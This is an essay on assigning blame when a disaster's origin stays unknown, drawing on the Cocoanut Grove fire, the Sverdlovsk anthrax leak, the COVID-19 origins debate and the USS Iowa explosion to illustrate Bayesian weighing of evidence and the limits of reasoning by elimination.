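# Assigning blame for disasters whose origin stays unknown, and making AI incidents traceable

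## What it means for the origin of a disaster to stay unknown

After a disaster, investigators usually look for its origin, the first event in the chain that led to it, such as the first infection in an epidemic or the first spark of a fire. Sometimes they never find one that everyone accepts. Courts, governments and insurers still have to decide who was at fault, who pays and what to change. The people who build and run AI systems face this problem before anything goes wrong, because they choose what a later investigator will be able to look up.

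The fire at the Cocoanut Grove, a Boston nightclub, is thoroughly documented. It broke out on the evening of November 28, 1942 in a basement bar called the Melody Lounge and killed 490 people. In his *Report Concerning the Cocoanut Grove Fire* (1943), the city's fire commissioner, William Arthur Reilly, placed the start in one corner of the bar. A sixteen-year-old busboy testified that he had lit a match there while seeing to a light bulb, then dropped it and stepped on it. Reilly could not find that the boy had caused the fire. He also found no evidence of arson or of the other causes he investigated, including faulty wiring, refrigerant gas and scraps of motion picture film. He entered the fire in his department's records as "of unknown origin". The official cause remains undetermined, according to the Arkansas Department of Public Safety's *Cocoanut Grove Fire*, though the rumour that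 the busboy started the fire has persisted.

### Origin and cause

Reilly did know why so many people died. A cloth false ceiling hung sixteen inches below the concrete one. The space between had too little oxygen for the cloth to burn completely, so it gave off carbon monoxide and other hot gases that would burn again as soon as they met fresh air. The gases escaped mainly through a stairway four feet wide, which drew like a chimney. Burning gas reached the street floor within two to four minutes of the first flame, and within five it had crossed the whole floor of the main building, before pouring out through the doors people were trying to use.

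A but-for cause is something without which the harm would not have happened. A contributing cause helped to produce the harm or made it worse, whether or not some harm would have happened anyway. The door at the head of the basement stairs had a panic bar, but a second lock made the bar useless. For someone who reached the door ahead of the flames and died there, the lock was a but-for cause. For someone whom the gas overtook at the far end of the building, it probably made no difference. Reilly thought that more people would have lived had all the exits been open, but he attributed most of the deaths to the speed of the fire. The lock was therefore a contributing cause of the disaster as a whole.

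The origin of a disaster is normally a but-for cause of everything that follows, but it is rarely the only one, and knowing it may do little to help prevent the next disaster. For example, Reilly recommended sprinklers, a ban on cloth false ceilings, and separate escape routes for flame and people, and this advice doesn't depend on what lit the cloth.

A recent fire shows the same split, though more is known about its origin. On November 26, 2025, a fire killed 168 people at Wang Fuk Court, a Hong Kong housing estate under renovation. Contractors had used materials that were not fire-retardant, blocked escape routes and disabled fire systems, according to The Straits Times' *Hong Kong wraps up probe into ‘preventable’ deadly fire* (2026). *Experts reveal why deadly Hong Kong blaze spread so rapidly* (Chen, 2026) describes expert evidence to the inquiry that also pointed to design flaws.

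Investigators took longer to settle what lit the fire. A government task force judged it most likely accidental, having identified no ignition source other than cigarette ends, according to Xinhua's *Hong Kong residential complex fire likely sparked by lit cigarette ends* (2026). The task force could place the start only between 2:30 and 2:43 p.m., according to Global Times' *Hong Kong Wang Fuk Court fire likely sparked by lit cigarette ends* (2026). In October 2026 an independent committee conceded that it had no direct evidence of a lit cigarette, but judged from circumstantial evidence that one was highly likely to be the cause. Investigators had found two cigarette ends and the remains of a third, and 105 residents described workers smoking on the scaffolding, as Kashevarova (2026) reported in *Названа причина пожара в ЖК Wang Fuk Court в Гонконге*. This evidence gives a good answer to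 what kind of thing started the fire but would not be enough to convict any particular smoker, so whether an origin counts as unknown depends partly on what someone wants to use the answer for.

### Blame, liability and accountability

Blame is a moral judgment that someone acted wrongly and deserves reproach for it. It depends mainly on what the person did and what they knew, or should have known, at the time. Criminal law makes a formal version of this judgment, as it did after the Cocoanut Grove fire. Barnett Welansky, who controlled the club, had been in hospital for twelve days when it burned, but a jury convicted him of manslaughter and he received twelve to fifteen years in prison. His lawyers had asked the trial judge to tell the jury to acquit him if somebody else started the fire and nothing he did or failed to do had led to it. The judge refused, and in *Commonwealth v. Welansky*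 (1944) the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court agreed with him. It reasoned that fire is a constant danger in any public place, so the prosecution had only to prove that people died because Welansky recklessly disregarded their safety "in the event of fire from any cause".

Causation still mattered to the court. Prosecutors had also shown that the club's wiring was defective, but the court held that this could not support a guilty verdict because they had not shown that Welansky knew of the defect or that it had anything to do with the fire or the deaths. They did not need to prove the fire's origin. The judges thought the busboy's match had apparently set the palm tree alight, while the fire commissioner had declined to go that far, but this disagreement did not affect the outcome.

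This reasoning does not extend to the busboy. Welansky could be held responsible for the exits no matter what ignited the ceiling. The busboy could be blamed only for starting the fire, so accusing him required knowing the cause, which Reilly could not find.

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm, and it can exist without blame. Under strict liability, for instance, a party must pay even if nobody proves it was careless. But a claimant ordinarily has to connect the defendant to the loss, so liability is the hardest to establish when the cause is unknown, although some rules set the payment in proportion to the probability that the defendant caused the harm. A defendant can also be connected to the loss by having made the disaster worse, even if its origin is unknown. For example, a landlord who blocks a fire escape may owe money to the people trapped by it, regardless of who started the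 fire.

Accountability is a duty to explain one's conduct to a body that can judge it and impose consequences. It requires only that the person had charge of a dangerous thing and that the thing did harm. The Beirut port explosion of August 4, 2020 killed more than 220 people. Lebanese authorities attribute it to a fire in a warehouse where tons of ammonium nitrate fertiliser had sat for years, despite repeated warnings to senior officials. Naharnet's *Nassar says port blast indictment expected within 60-90 days* (2026) reports that families were still asking on the sixth anniversary who had brought the fertiliser, who had stored it and who had set it off. Nobody had yet answered for any of it. On December 4, 2026, the investigating judge was about to summon some 40 defendants in the last stage before an indictment, according to MTV Lebanon's *تفجير المرفأ... بالأسماء*. Waiting to learn the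 origin before demanding these explanations would be a mistake, because the people who owe them are often the ones who know the origin.

### Four ways to lose an origin

The simplest reason a disaster's origin stays unknown is that nobody recorded it. By the time people noticed the fire at the Cocoanut Grove, a palm tree and part of the ceiling were already burning. Physical evidence can sometimes replace the missing observation, if someone examines it before it disappears.

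The origin of a disaster can stay unknown because someone destroyed the record. The loss is permanent unless copies exist or the event left other traces that the destroyer did not control.

Someone may instead withhold the evidence. This kind of loss is the easiest to remedy because the evidence still exists, and a court order, a leak or a change of government can release it. But outsiders often can't tell a withheld record from a destroyed one, and a withheld record may be destroyed before it is released.

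The fourth way an origin can stay unknown is that plenty of evidence survives but fits every explanation equally well. The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable a piece of evidence is under one explanation than under another. When the ratio is one, the evidence favors neither explanation, and more observations of the same sort won't change that.

People still argue about whether the anthrax epidemic that struck Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, in the late 1970s was natural or deliberate. About 95 percent of the cases that doctors saw were uncomplicated skin infections, and *The Rhodesian Anthrax Epidemic* presents this as an argument for a natural origin. But one would also expect skin infections if somebody had deliberately infected the cattle. The disease's apparent failure to spread to neighbouring countries looks more promising as a test, since borders don't stop natural outbreaks,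 but poor reporting in those countries could also explain the lack of known cases. Only a new type of evidence, about which the rival explanations make different predictions, can settle this sort of dispute.

Real cases mix these. The quarrel over the origin of COVID-19 involves both missing records and evidence that each side reads its own way.

### Sverdlovsk, 1979

In April and May 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million now called Yekaterinburg. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American agencies suspected that spores had escaped from a military laboratory in the city. In 1988 two Soviet physicians presented the meat account in the United States. They reported 96 cases, 79 intestinal and 17 of the skin, with all 64 deaths among the intestinal cases. The biologist Matthew Meselson and several colleagues who heard them thought the account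 was plausible but lacked evidence. An honest inquiry that had to close that year would have recorded the origin as unknown.

*The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) reports that local medical officials told the researchers the KGB had confiscated the hospital and public health files. According to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records. The cause remained in dispute even after a Russian newspaper quoted President Boris Yeltsin in May 1992 as saying that the KGB had admitted it was military. The chairman of a committee that Yeltsin himself had created then expressed doubt about it.

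Two bodies of evidence settled the origin of the 1979 Soviet anthrax epidemic without the missing files. Pathologists who performed autopsies that year had kept tissue and notes. Their findings, which Meselson summarised in *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic* (1993), indicated that the victims had inhaled spores. This is very hard to reconcile with contaminated meat as the cause, though it does not identify where the spores came from.

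Meselson and colleagues went to the city in 1992 and again in 1993. They started from a government list of 68 dead and checked it against gravestones, autopsy notes and interviews with families. Then they plotted where 66 patients would have been in the daytime during the first week of April. Fifty-seven fell within a strip about four kilometres long that ran south from the military microbiology facility, Compound 19, to the edge of the city. Five patients who lived and worked outside the strip had attended reserve training at an army base inside it, starting on Monday, April 2, and had gone home each evening. Between that morning and the first recorded illness on April 4, the wind blew along the line of the strip only on April 2. Livestock had died in six villages further out along the same line, as far as 50 kilometres away.

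Those dead animals had been the main evidence for the meat story, but once the team mapped them along with the wind direction, they became some of the best evidence against it.

The Russian committee chairman had reasonably objected that a leak from Compound 19 should have caused far more cases close by than further downwind. The team answered that a plume widens as it travels. They calculated that the dose along its centre line falls 40-fold between 300 metres and three kilometres, but the total dose across its width falls only fourfold. They had no firm explanation for why there were no victims under 24. Neither point comes close to making the meat explanation credible.

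So an origin that looked lost in 1988 had a place and a date by 1994. By the strict definition, though, the first event in the chain is still uncertain. Meselson and colleagues wrote that the cause of the release was still unknown. *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens* (Sahl, Pearson and colleagues, 2016) reports that local sources blame an air filter that staff had compromised during maintenance. The same team recovered the bacterium's genome from the tissue of two victims and found no sign of genetic engineering, which no laboratory could have determined in 1979. The death toll is still uncertain. People in Russia treat the whole affair as an open question, according to The National Interest's *The Story of the Deadly Anthrax Outbreak*, so an origin can be established without being accepted.

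The origin of the Sverdlovsk outbreak was eventually found, but nobody could have known at the time that it would be. Finding it took the collapse of the Soviet Union, pathologists who had kept their specimens, and an American archive that happened to have weather reports from the city's airport. An official deciding a claim in 1980 could not have distinguished Sverdlovsk from a case like the Cocoanut Grove fire, whose origin is still unknown after more than eighty years, and waiting for an answer would have been a poor policy in both cases.

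Institutions should therefore usually decide as if the origin will never be known, and base their decisions on what they can establish, such as the state of the exits or who ignored a warning. Russia did something like this when it compensated the Sverdlovsk families. The law it relied on dates from April 4, 1992, two months before Meselson's team began its fieldwork.

Leaving room to reopen the case then mostly requires preserving the samples and files. The original finding should also state which explanations were excluded and what evidence would change the conclusion. A person whom an inquiry has cleared deserves at some point to be left alone, so a sensible rule would allow reopening only for evidence that the first inquiry did not have, such as the wind data and the tissue at Sverdlovsk, and not for new arguments about the old evidence.

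## Weighing rival explanations: the origin of COVID-19

The wind data and tissue samples from Sverdlovsk changed minds because contaminated meat could hardly have produced them. Most evidence is much weaker, so investigators have to combine many pieces that support different explanations. The standard method is Bayesian reasoning, in which investigators express their belief in an explanation as odds and revise the odds with each new piece of evidence.

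### The procedure

The investigator first lists the possible explanations. A missing one does damage, because the listed ones then share out probability that belongs to it. Next come the starting odds, which usually reflect how often each kind of cause has produced similar disasters. The investigator then estimates a likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by all the ratios:

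odds after = odds before × ratio 1 × ratio 2 × ...

Dividing the odds by one plus the odds turns them into a probability, so odds of 3 to 1 mean 75 percent.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a warehouse burns down and the only serious explanations are an electrical fault and arson by the owner. Among similar fires there is one arson for every four electrical faults, so the odds of arson start at 1 to 4. The owner had doubled his insurance a month earlier. If 10 percent of arsonists do that and 1 percent of other owners do, this evidence multiplies the odds of arson by 10, raising them to 2.5 to 1. An investigator then finds beads of melted copper on the wiring where the fire began. She would expect them after 80 percent of electrical fires and 16 percent of arsons, so this evidence divides the odds of arson by 5, lowering them to 1 to 2, a probability of about 33 percent.

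A colleague objects that fire melts live wiring no matter what started it, so investigators should find beads after 64 percent of arsons. That estimate lowers the ratio from 5 to 1.25 and raises the probability of arson to 67 percent. The two investigators disagree only about how often arson leaves beads, but that is enough for the colleague to accuse the owner and the first investigator to clear him.

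Multiplying ratios is only correct if the pieces of evidence are independent. Suppose a second insurer reports that the owner doubled his cover there too. On its own, this report would also have a ratio of 10, and multiplying by it would take the first investigator from 33 to 83 percent. But an owner who raises his cover with one insurer will probably raise it with the other, whatever his reason. The correct ratio compares how probable the second increase is under each explanation, given the first. If that ratio is 1.2, she should move only to 38 percent.

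The last step is to repeat the calculation with the highest and lowest ratios that an informed person could defend. Here the result ranges from 38 to 71 percent, depending on the ratio assigned to the beads. Reporting the midpoint would hide that a laboratory test on burnt wiring could settle most of the disagreement.

### What WHO's advisers concluded

Doctors in Wuhan, China, reported the first cases of COVID-19 in December 2019. Countries have since reported more than 7 million deaths to the World Health Organization (WHO), which estimates the true toll at 20 million or more. In 2021 WHO set up a panel of 27 scientists, the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens (SAGO), to study where the virus came from. The panel published its conclusions on June 27, 2025, in WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2*.

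SAGO considered four hypotheses. It judged that the available evidence best supports natural spillover, in which the virus passed to people directly from bats or through another animal, though it could not say when, where or how. It found no new evidence that frozen goods had brought the virus to a Wuhan market from abroad. It also found no scientific evidence favouring deliberate laboratory manipulation of the virus over natural mutation and recombination. SAGO said it could neither rule out nor prove the fourth hypothesis, an accident during field or laboratory research, because it lacked the information to assess it.

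WHO had asked China for hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, more detail on the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, and information on work and safety conditions in the city's laboratories. China has shared none of this, according to WHO (2025). SAGO had also asked for the health records of laboratory staff. It also sought information from Germany and the United States, including the data behind government reports on the origin, but it had not received everything it needed when it finished. It had no original raw data from any source. Three members, from China, Russia and Cambodia, asked the panel not to list them as authors. A fourth, Carlos Morel, made the same request and resigned two weeks before publication.

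SAGO judged spillover "best supported by the available data," but those data are uneven. The panel relied mainly on published papers, and scientists have published far more about the market than about the laboratories, whose records remain closed. No one can convert SAGO's judgment into odds without guessing what those records contain.

### The evidence for the market

Some of the best arguments and replies on both sides come from a debate with a $100,000 stake between the Israeli entrepreneur Saar Wilf and the programmer Peter Miller. Wilf, helped by the biotech entrepreneur Yuri Deigin, argued that the pandemic began with a laboratory accident, and Miller argued that it began at the market. *Practically-A-Book Review*, a long Astral Codex Ten blog post by someone who watched the whole debate, summarises the exchanges.

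The Huanan Seafood Market in Wuhan sold live raccoon dogs, which can catch the virus. In one early study, 55 percent of the 47 confirmed patients who fell ill before January 1, 2020, had a link to the market, compared with 8.2 percent of those who fell ill in the next three weeks. In 2022 Worobey and colleagues mapped 174 known cases from December 2019 and found that an unexpectedly large share of the patients lived close to the market. The pattern held even when they left out everyone with a known link to the market.

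Doctors may have found cases near the market because they looked there. Under the first case definition, a patient with a link to the market qualified on three clinical signs, while others needed four. WHO's panel also thought that hospitals near the market might have supplied more of the data. Miller answered that officials started looking for market links only on December 30, after the 40 earliest patients had fallen ill, and that about half of those patients had such a link. His answer addresses deliberate searching better than the location of hospitals. The share of linked patients and the map of patients' homes also depend on much the same list of cases, so a bias toward the market in that list would inflate both, and they should not count as two independent pieces of evidence.

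Even a perfect map could not show that an animal infected anyone, because an infected person could have brought the virus into a crowded market, where it then spread. The virus would have had to spread elsewhere first. To look for this earlier spread, Chinese scientists tested 43,850 blood samples that 32,484 people had donated in Wuhan before 2020, and found no antibodies to the virus. That is good evidence against a large hidden epidemic but weak evidence against a small one. If a hundred people in the city of about 12 million had been infected, the sample would have included only about 0.3 of them on average.

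The virus's early family tree provides a second line of evidence. The first patients carried two lineages that differ by two mutations. Lineage A is closer to the related bat viruses, so it should be older, but lineage B was about twice as common and more genetically varied. Pekar and colleagues calculated in 2022 that B had very probably started spreading among people first. Miller explained this by proposing that both lineages developed in animals and infected people separately, a few days apart. Two infections from a shipment of sick animals would not be surprising, but two laboratory leaks that both came to light near the same market would be a strange coincidence.

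Deigin replied that lineage A could have mutated into B in people, and that B might have become more common because it reached a crowded market. Every known patient from the market had lineage B, although one surface there tested positive for A. After the debate, a Chinese team reported what looked like an intermediate between the two lineages in a patient in Shanghai. A genuine intermediate would count against two separate spillovers. Miller suspected that it was a later mutation back towards the older form, and pointed out that a single spillover followed by a mutation would also fit an animal origin. Even if the two-lineage argument failed, the evidence from the early patients would still support the market.

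Nobody has found an infected animal. Jesse Bloom analysed samples from the market and found the virus most often alongside the DNA of a fish that cannot catch it, and not particularly often alongside raccoon dog DNA. Infected people had probably spread the virus around the market by the time the samples were taken, so the samples are little help in deciding between the hypotheses.

### The evidence for a laboratory accident

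The strongest evidence for a laboratory origin is that the pandemic began in Wuhan. The Wuhan Institute of Virology probably holds one of the world's largest collections of bat samples. According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the American intelligence agencies, the institute's researchers worked on SARS-like coronaviruses at the second-lowest of four safety levels despite warnings (ODNI, 2023). One estimate in the debate was that 1.5 percent of natural pandemics of this kind would begin in Wuhan. Miller wanted to raise that to between 5 and 10 percent because the city is a trading centre. If a laboratory pandemic of this kind would almost certainly begin in Wuhan, an outbreak there is between 10 and 67 times as likely under a laboratory origin as under a natural one.

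A laboratory can release only a virus that it holds or that its staff have caught. The direct ancestor of the COVID-19 virus should be more than 99 percent identical to it. The closest relative known to have been in the institute's collection is 96.2 percent identical, and the closest known anywhere is 96.8 percent. ODNI had no indication that the institute held a closer relative before the pandemic.

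How much the missing ancestor counts against an accident depends on how well outsiders knew the institute's virus collection. Miller argued that they knew it well, because the institute regularly published lists of its viruses, most recently in mid-2019. But according to the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Updated Assessment on COVID-19 Origins*, the institute collected eight coronaviruses from a mine in 2015 and did not fully disclose them until 2021. The assessment also describes how a researcher might have caught an unknown virus while sampling animals and never sequenced it. The missing ancestor therefore makes an accident less likely, but by less than Miller supposed.

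Another argument concerns the furin cleavage site, a short stretch of the genome that helps the virus enter human airway cells. None of the roughly 1,500 other known viruses in the virus's group has one. In 2018 the Wuhan institute and American partners applied for a grant, in a proposal called DEFUSE, to add such sites to coronaviruses. Deigin thought the institute had gone ahead without the grant.

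Miller replied that the funder had rejected the proposal, that the proposal had assigned this work to the University of North Carolina, and that virologists expected the form of the site in the actual virus to work badly. More distantly related coronaviruses have acquired similar sites in nature. Early drafts of the proposal, released after the debate, weakened the point about North Carolina because, in one comment, an American partner promised the Chinese team some of the laboratory tests.

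The furin site bears only on whether somebody engineered the virus. If a researcher caught a natural virus in a cave, its furin site would be just as surprising as if the virus had spilled over at the market. This is a good reason to treat manipulation and accident separately, as SAGO did. An analyst who merges them can count evidence for engineering as evidence for an accident, then answer objections to engineering by pointing out that an accident doesn't require it.

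People who argue for a leak often point out that several of the institute's researchers fell ill in the autumn of 2019. Some of their symptoms were consistent with COVID-19, but also with colds and allergies, and doctors had confirmed other illnesses in some of them. ODNI concluded that the illnesses support neither hypothesis. Some people in any large workplace are ill every autumn, so the likelihood ratio is close to one.

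### What the intelligence agencies concluded

American intelligence agencies have had access to secret reporting as well as the scientific papers, and they still disagree. In August 2021 the National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments, and four agencies favoured a natural origin with low confidence. One agency favoured a laboratory incident with moderate confidence, and three could not decide. By June 2023, according to ProPublica, two agencies favoured a laboratory incident, the FBI with moderate confidence and the Department of Energy with low confidence.

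The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) was undecided until January 2025, when it said with low confidence that a research-related origin was more likely. It said both origins remained plausible, according to HealthDay's *CIA Now Backs Lab Leak Theory for COVID-19, but Confidence Remains Low*. The agency had reanalysed existing intelligence and had no new evidence, according to Fortune (2025). A Council memo from the same month became public in June 2026 after a campaign group sued for it. It shows that the Council and four agencies still favoured a natural origin, according to U.S. Right to Know's *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study*. Two agencies had changed their confidence in some judgments because of new reporting, but the government blacked out their names. Also in June 2026, ODNI's press release *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That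 Sparked COVID* asserted a laboratory origin outright and accused a former American health official of suppressing it.

Counting agencies is a poor way to use these judgments, because the agencies share much of their evidence. ODNI attributes their differences largely to how they weigh intelligence reports against scientific publications and how they treat the gaps in both. A confidence level describes the quality of the evidence, so "low confidence" could accompany a probability of 55 percent or 80 percent. The CIA's change should therefore change an outsider's view only slightly. The FBI and the Department of Energy also reached their conclusion for different reasons, which ODNI did not explain. Their agreement strengthens the case for a laboratory incident if each accepts the other's reasons, but adds little if each rejects them.

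The agencies do agree that, to settle the question, they would need either to identify the specific route by which an animal infected a person or to prove that a Wuhan laboratory was handling the virus or its close ancestor before the outbreak.

### A test of the method

The debate between Wilf and Miller was also an unusually careful attempt to quantify this evidence. Wilf's company, Rootclaim, publishes Bayesian analyses of disputed questions, and he had offered to bet $100,000 on any of them. He and Miller agreed on two judges, one trained in microbiology and immunology and the other an applied mathematician with experience in virology. The judges received $5,000 each, spent about 100 hours on the case, and separately decided in favor of a natural origin.

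The estimates differed much more than the verdicts. Astral Codex Ten compared the final odds of six people: the two debaters, the two judges, the blog's author and another viewer. The odds spanned 23 orders of magnitude, mostly because of Miller's figure, which he had offered as mockery, as Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate* later clarified. Without it, they still spanned about seven orders of magnitude. Even the four people who had taken neither side differed by a factor of 50, enough to turn a probability of 80 percent into 7 percent.

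Much of the disagreement was over how much more likely the early cluster at the market was under a natural origin than under a laboratory leak. Miller reasoned that about one in 10,000 people in Wuhan worked at the market, so a virus from a laboratory had a one in 10,000 chance of surfacing there. Wilf objected that even a natural outbreak had less than a 3 percent chance of starting at this market, since the spillovers of the first SARS virus had mostly happened at restaurants and among other food handlers. He also put the chance under a laboratory leak at 1 percent or more, because the market was crowded and badly ventilated and several later Chinese outbreaks had surfaced in similar places. Miller attributed those outbreaks to contaminated frozen goods.

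Wilf's figures give a ratio of at most 3 in favour of natural origin, and he thought the lack of any infected animal lowered it further. Astral Codex Ten first put the ratio at 10,000, then lowered it to 500 after Wilf's objections. Starting from even odds, a ratio of 10,000 gives a 99.99 percent probability of natural origin, 500 gives 99.8 percent, and 3 gives 75 percent. Combining the same figures with the ratio for the city gives odds ranging from 22 to 1 in favour of the laboratory to 1,000 to 1 in favour of the market, before accounting for the genome or the starting odds.

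Wilf was right that ratios as extreme as Miller's are rarely believable, because even a small chance that the argument behind them is mistaken greatly reduces them. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that Miller misjudged how outbreaks surface, and that if he did, a laboratory virus had a 10 percent chance of appearing first at the market. The overall chance of it appearing there first is then about 0.11 percent instead of 0.01 percent, which reduces the ratio from 10,000 to about 900.

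An analyst has to make this correction for every ratio or for none. Wilf had already lowered his own figures to allow for error. He could have claimed that the furin site had a one in a million chance of evolving naturally, but he used one in 20. He complained in *Rootclaim's COVID-19 Origins debate results* (Wilf, 2024) that judges who averaged his cautious numbers with Miller's extreme ones were bound to favour Miller. His point about the arithmetic is fair, but the judges said that they had relied mainly on ordinary reasoning. One wrote 30,000 words on the evidence and added a calculation only because he had criticised Wilf's at such length.

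The debate tested facts better than it produced a number. Wilf had cited a patient with no link to the market who supposedly fell ill on December 8, before any known market case. Miller produced an interview in which the man said he had gone to hospital that day with a dental problem and caught the virus about a week later. Wilf questioned the interview because it was anonymous, but the case still lost much of its value as evidence of earlier spread. Such questioning can improve the ratios before anyone multiplies them.

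Astral Codex Ten's estimate of the probability of a natural origin rose from about 50 percent to 90 percent. A group of experienced forecasters who studied the question separately settled on 75 percent. Rootclaim raised its estimate for a laboratory leak. On the public evidence, a natural origin is more likely than not, but the estimates are too unstable to support a decision that depends on whether the probability is 75 or 90 percent.

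### What concealment shows about the truth

Withholding evidence suggests guilt only to the extent that a guilty party would be more likely to withhold it than an innocent one. This applies to China's secrecy, which many people regard as the best evidence of a laboratory leak because they think an innocent government would have opened its files.

A government that wanted to avoid embarrassment had reasons to hide either origin. A market outbreak would show that officials had tolerated a dangerous trade in live animals after the first SARS epidemic. China denied that the market sold raccoon dogs, but a visiting virologist's photograph from 2014 later showed otherwise. It has also withheld information about both the market's animals and the laboratories. Suppose, again using invented figures, that the chance of such secrecy is 95 percent after a laboratory leak and 80 percent after a market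 spillover. The ratio is then about 1.2, so someone who initially thought a leak was 50 percent likely should raise that to 54 percent.

A government may also be secretive because it doesn't know what happened. According to ODNI's *Unclassified Summary of Assessment on COVID-19 Origins*, American agencies judged that Chinese officials probably did not know about the virus before the outbreak, and that if it leaked from a laboratory, they were probably unaware of this in the first months. The agencies attributed China's obstruction partly to its government's own uncertainty about where an inquiry might lead, and partly to frustration at what it saw as political pressure. A government that doesn't know what its files contain may withhold them as a precaution, in which case its refusal shows only that it feared what an inquiry might find.

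The same comparison applies to destroying evidence, which looks worse than withholding it. In early 2020 China's National Health Commission told laboratories to burn their virus samples or transfer them to approved facilities, as U.S. Right to Know's *Report shows U.S. intelligence on the Wuhan Institute of Virology is thin* describes. Because the order went to every laboratory and offered an alternative to destruction, it fits an attempt to control a dangerous new virus, or information about it in general, as well as an attempt to hide a lab leak. An order to one institute to destroy one set of samples would have been very suspicious.

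Concealment is stronger evidence of guilt when it is selective and the party knows what it is hiding. If China had released everything about the market and withheld only the institute's records, that would favour a leak, because officials with nothing to fear from those records could easily have cleared the institute by releasing them. Giving up a valuable chance to prove one's innocence is also evidence of guilt when there is no plausible innocent reason for doing so. Courts sometimes penalise a party for missing evidence on other grounds, such as deterrence, but such a penalty does not make the accusation more probable.

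Secrecy also means that the lack of evidence for a leak counts only weakly against one, because proof of an accident would probably be in records that outsiders have never seen. ODNI believes that the institute keeps blood samples and health records for all its laboratory staff. Institute officials have said that staff samples tested negative for antibodies to the virus, but WHO has not received the health records it requested. Independent tests of samples from late 2019, with proof of when the institute took them and from whom, would change the odds more than another reanalysis of the early cases.

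## Testing an accusation reached by elimination: four industrial and military accidents

Investigators who find no direct evidence for any cause sometimes name one anyway, because they think they have excluded all the others. The argument is logically valid. If only the wiring, a cigarette or an arsonist could have started a fire, and the wiring and a cigarette did not, then an arsonist did. But investigators can leave the real cause off the list or wrongly exclude it, and then their conclusion is false.

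### What elimination can prove

An invented example shows how quickly an argument by elimination weakens. Suppose that of every 100 explosions, 2 are deliberate, 90 have known accidental causes, and 8 have accidental causes that nobody has recognised yet. Investigators test for every known cause and find none. If their tests are perfect, only the other 10 explosions remain possible, so the chance that this one was deliberate is 2 in 10, or 20 percent. If the tests miss a true cause one time in twenty, 4.5 of the 90 also remain, and the chance falls to 2 in 14.5, about 14 percent. Even if there were no unrecognised causes, and 98 of the 100 explosions had known accidental causes, the same imperfect tests would leave only a 29 percent chance that the explosion was deliberate.

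The tests have raised the probability of a deliberate act from 2 percent to 14 percent. That is a good reason to investigate the people involved more closely, but far from enough to accuse any of them.

Elimination also tends to leave arson or sabotage as the last remaining cause, whether or not anyone committed it. Laboratory examination can rule out a wire or a battery, but it cannot show that nobody struck a match.

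Fire investigators call this reasoning "negative corpus". They had long used it when the 2011 edition of NFPA 921, the National Fire Protection Association's guide to fire investigation, rejected it, as Smith recounts in *The Death of Negative Corpus* (2012). Under the guide, investigators may still use reliable data to disprove a hypothesis, but they may not name an ignition source "for which no supporting evidence exists" just because they believe they have excluded the others. The rule covers accidental causes as well as arson. If they have rejected every hypothesis, or if two or more remain, they must call the cause undetermined. As an exception, when the ignition source has disappeared, they may infer how the fire started, provided the inference rests on other data and fits all the known facts.

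A New Jersey judge applied these rules to a murder case in *State of New Jersey v. Ronal Ordonez-Lima* (Ostrer, 2024). A fire had killed two people in a Trenton row house on Christmas Day 2021. Video showed the defendant smoking alone on the porch shortly before flames appeared at the front door, and prosecutors alleged that his brother-in-law, who lived there, had hit him the previous evening. A detective ruled out accidental causes and concluded that someone had lit the fire on purpose. But wires ran up both sides of the door, and as far as he knew, no laboratory had examined them. He also couldn't identify what had burned first. A defence expert explained that a match won't light a bare wooden doorsill, any more than it would light a log. The detective admitted that his conclusion was partly speculation, and the judge barred him from giving it to the jury.

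The quarrel and the video are real evidence, and a jury can weigh them without help. The detective's opinion would have made them look stronger by implying a scientific finding that nobody had made.

### The gun captain of the USS Iowa

On April 19, 1989, five bags of propellant ignited in the open breech of a 16-inch gun aboard the battleship USS Iowa and killed 47 sailors. Everyone who could have described the last moments in the gun room died there. That August the head of the Navy, Admiral Carlisle Trost, wrote in a letter that exhaustive tests had ruled out the most logical accidental causes, including burning embers, friction, mechanical failure, unstable propellant and human error. He concluded that someone had most likely put a detonating device between the bags, and that the most likely person was Clayton Hartwig, the sailor in charge of the gun, who died in the explosion. The Naval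 History and Heritage Command's *The USS Iowa Tragedy* reproduces the letter.

The Navy also thought it had direct evidence. Hartwig had a life insurance policy that named a shipmate as beneficiary, but he had bought it more than two years earlier. Another sailor made a statement implicating him under intense questioning, then retracted it when investigators asked him to sign it. Later documents repeated the statement without mentioning the retraction. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) produced a psychological analysis of Hartwig after his death, so it could not interview him.

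The physical evidence was a residue on the shell that had been in the gun. Navy investigators first took it for the remains of an electronic timer. When laboratory work by the FBI and the Navy's own technicians contradicted this, the investigators decided that the residue came from a chemical igniter made of calcium hypochlorite, brake fluid and steel wool. They kept the same accusation despite adopting a completely different theory of the device, which suggests that the residue had never been their main reason for the accusation.

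Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), asked Sandia National Laboratories, a government weapons laboratory, to check the Navy's technical work. Sandia's final report appears in GAO's *U.S.S. Iowa Explosion* (1991). The team found steel wool on the shells from the two neighbouring guns, neither of which had exploded, and in grooves on the centre shell that the blast could not have reached. The supposed brake fluid matched a cleaning product that sailors used on the guns and that a salvage crew had poured in to free the stuck shell. The Navy could have compared the centre shell with the neighbouring ones itself, but it had lost those during the first investigation and did not find them until November 1990.

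The exclusions were also faulty. GAO's *Battleships* (1991) reports that impact was on the Navy's original list of seven accidental causes. The investigators knew that the mechanical rammer had pushed the powder bags too far into the gun, but they dismissed this as a cause after testing bags filled mostly with wooden pellets. Sandia used real powder. Each bag had loose pellets on top to bring it up to weight. When there were only a few, a hard shove could crack them and throw burning particles into the black powder of the next bag. On the eighteenth drop test, in May 1990, the powder exploded. The Navy suspended firing on all four of its battleships, and full-scale tests later produced more explosions.

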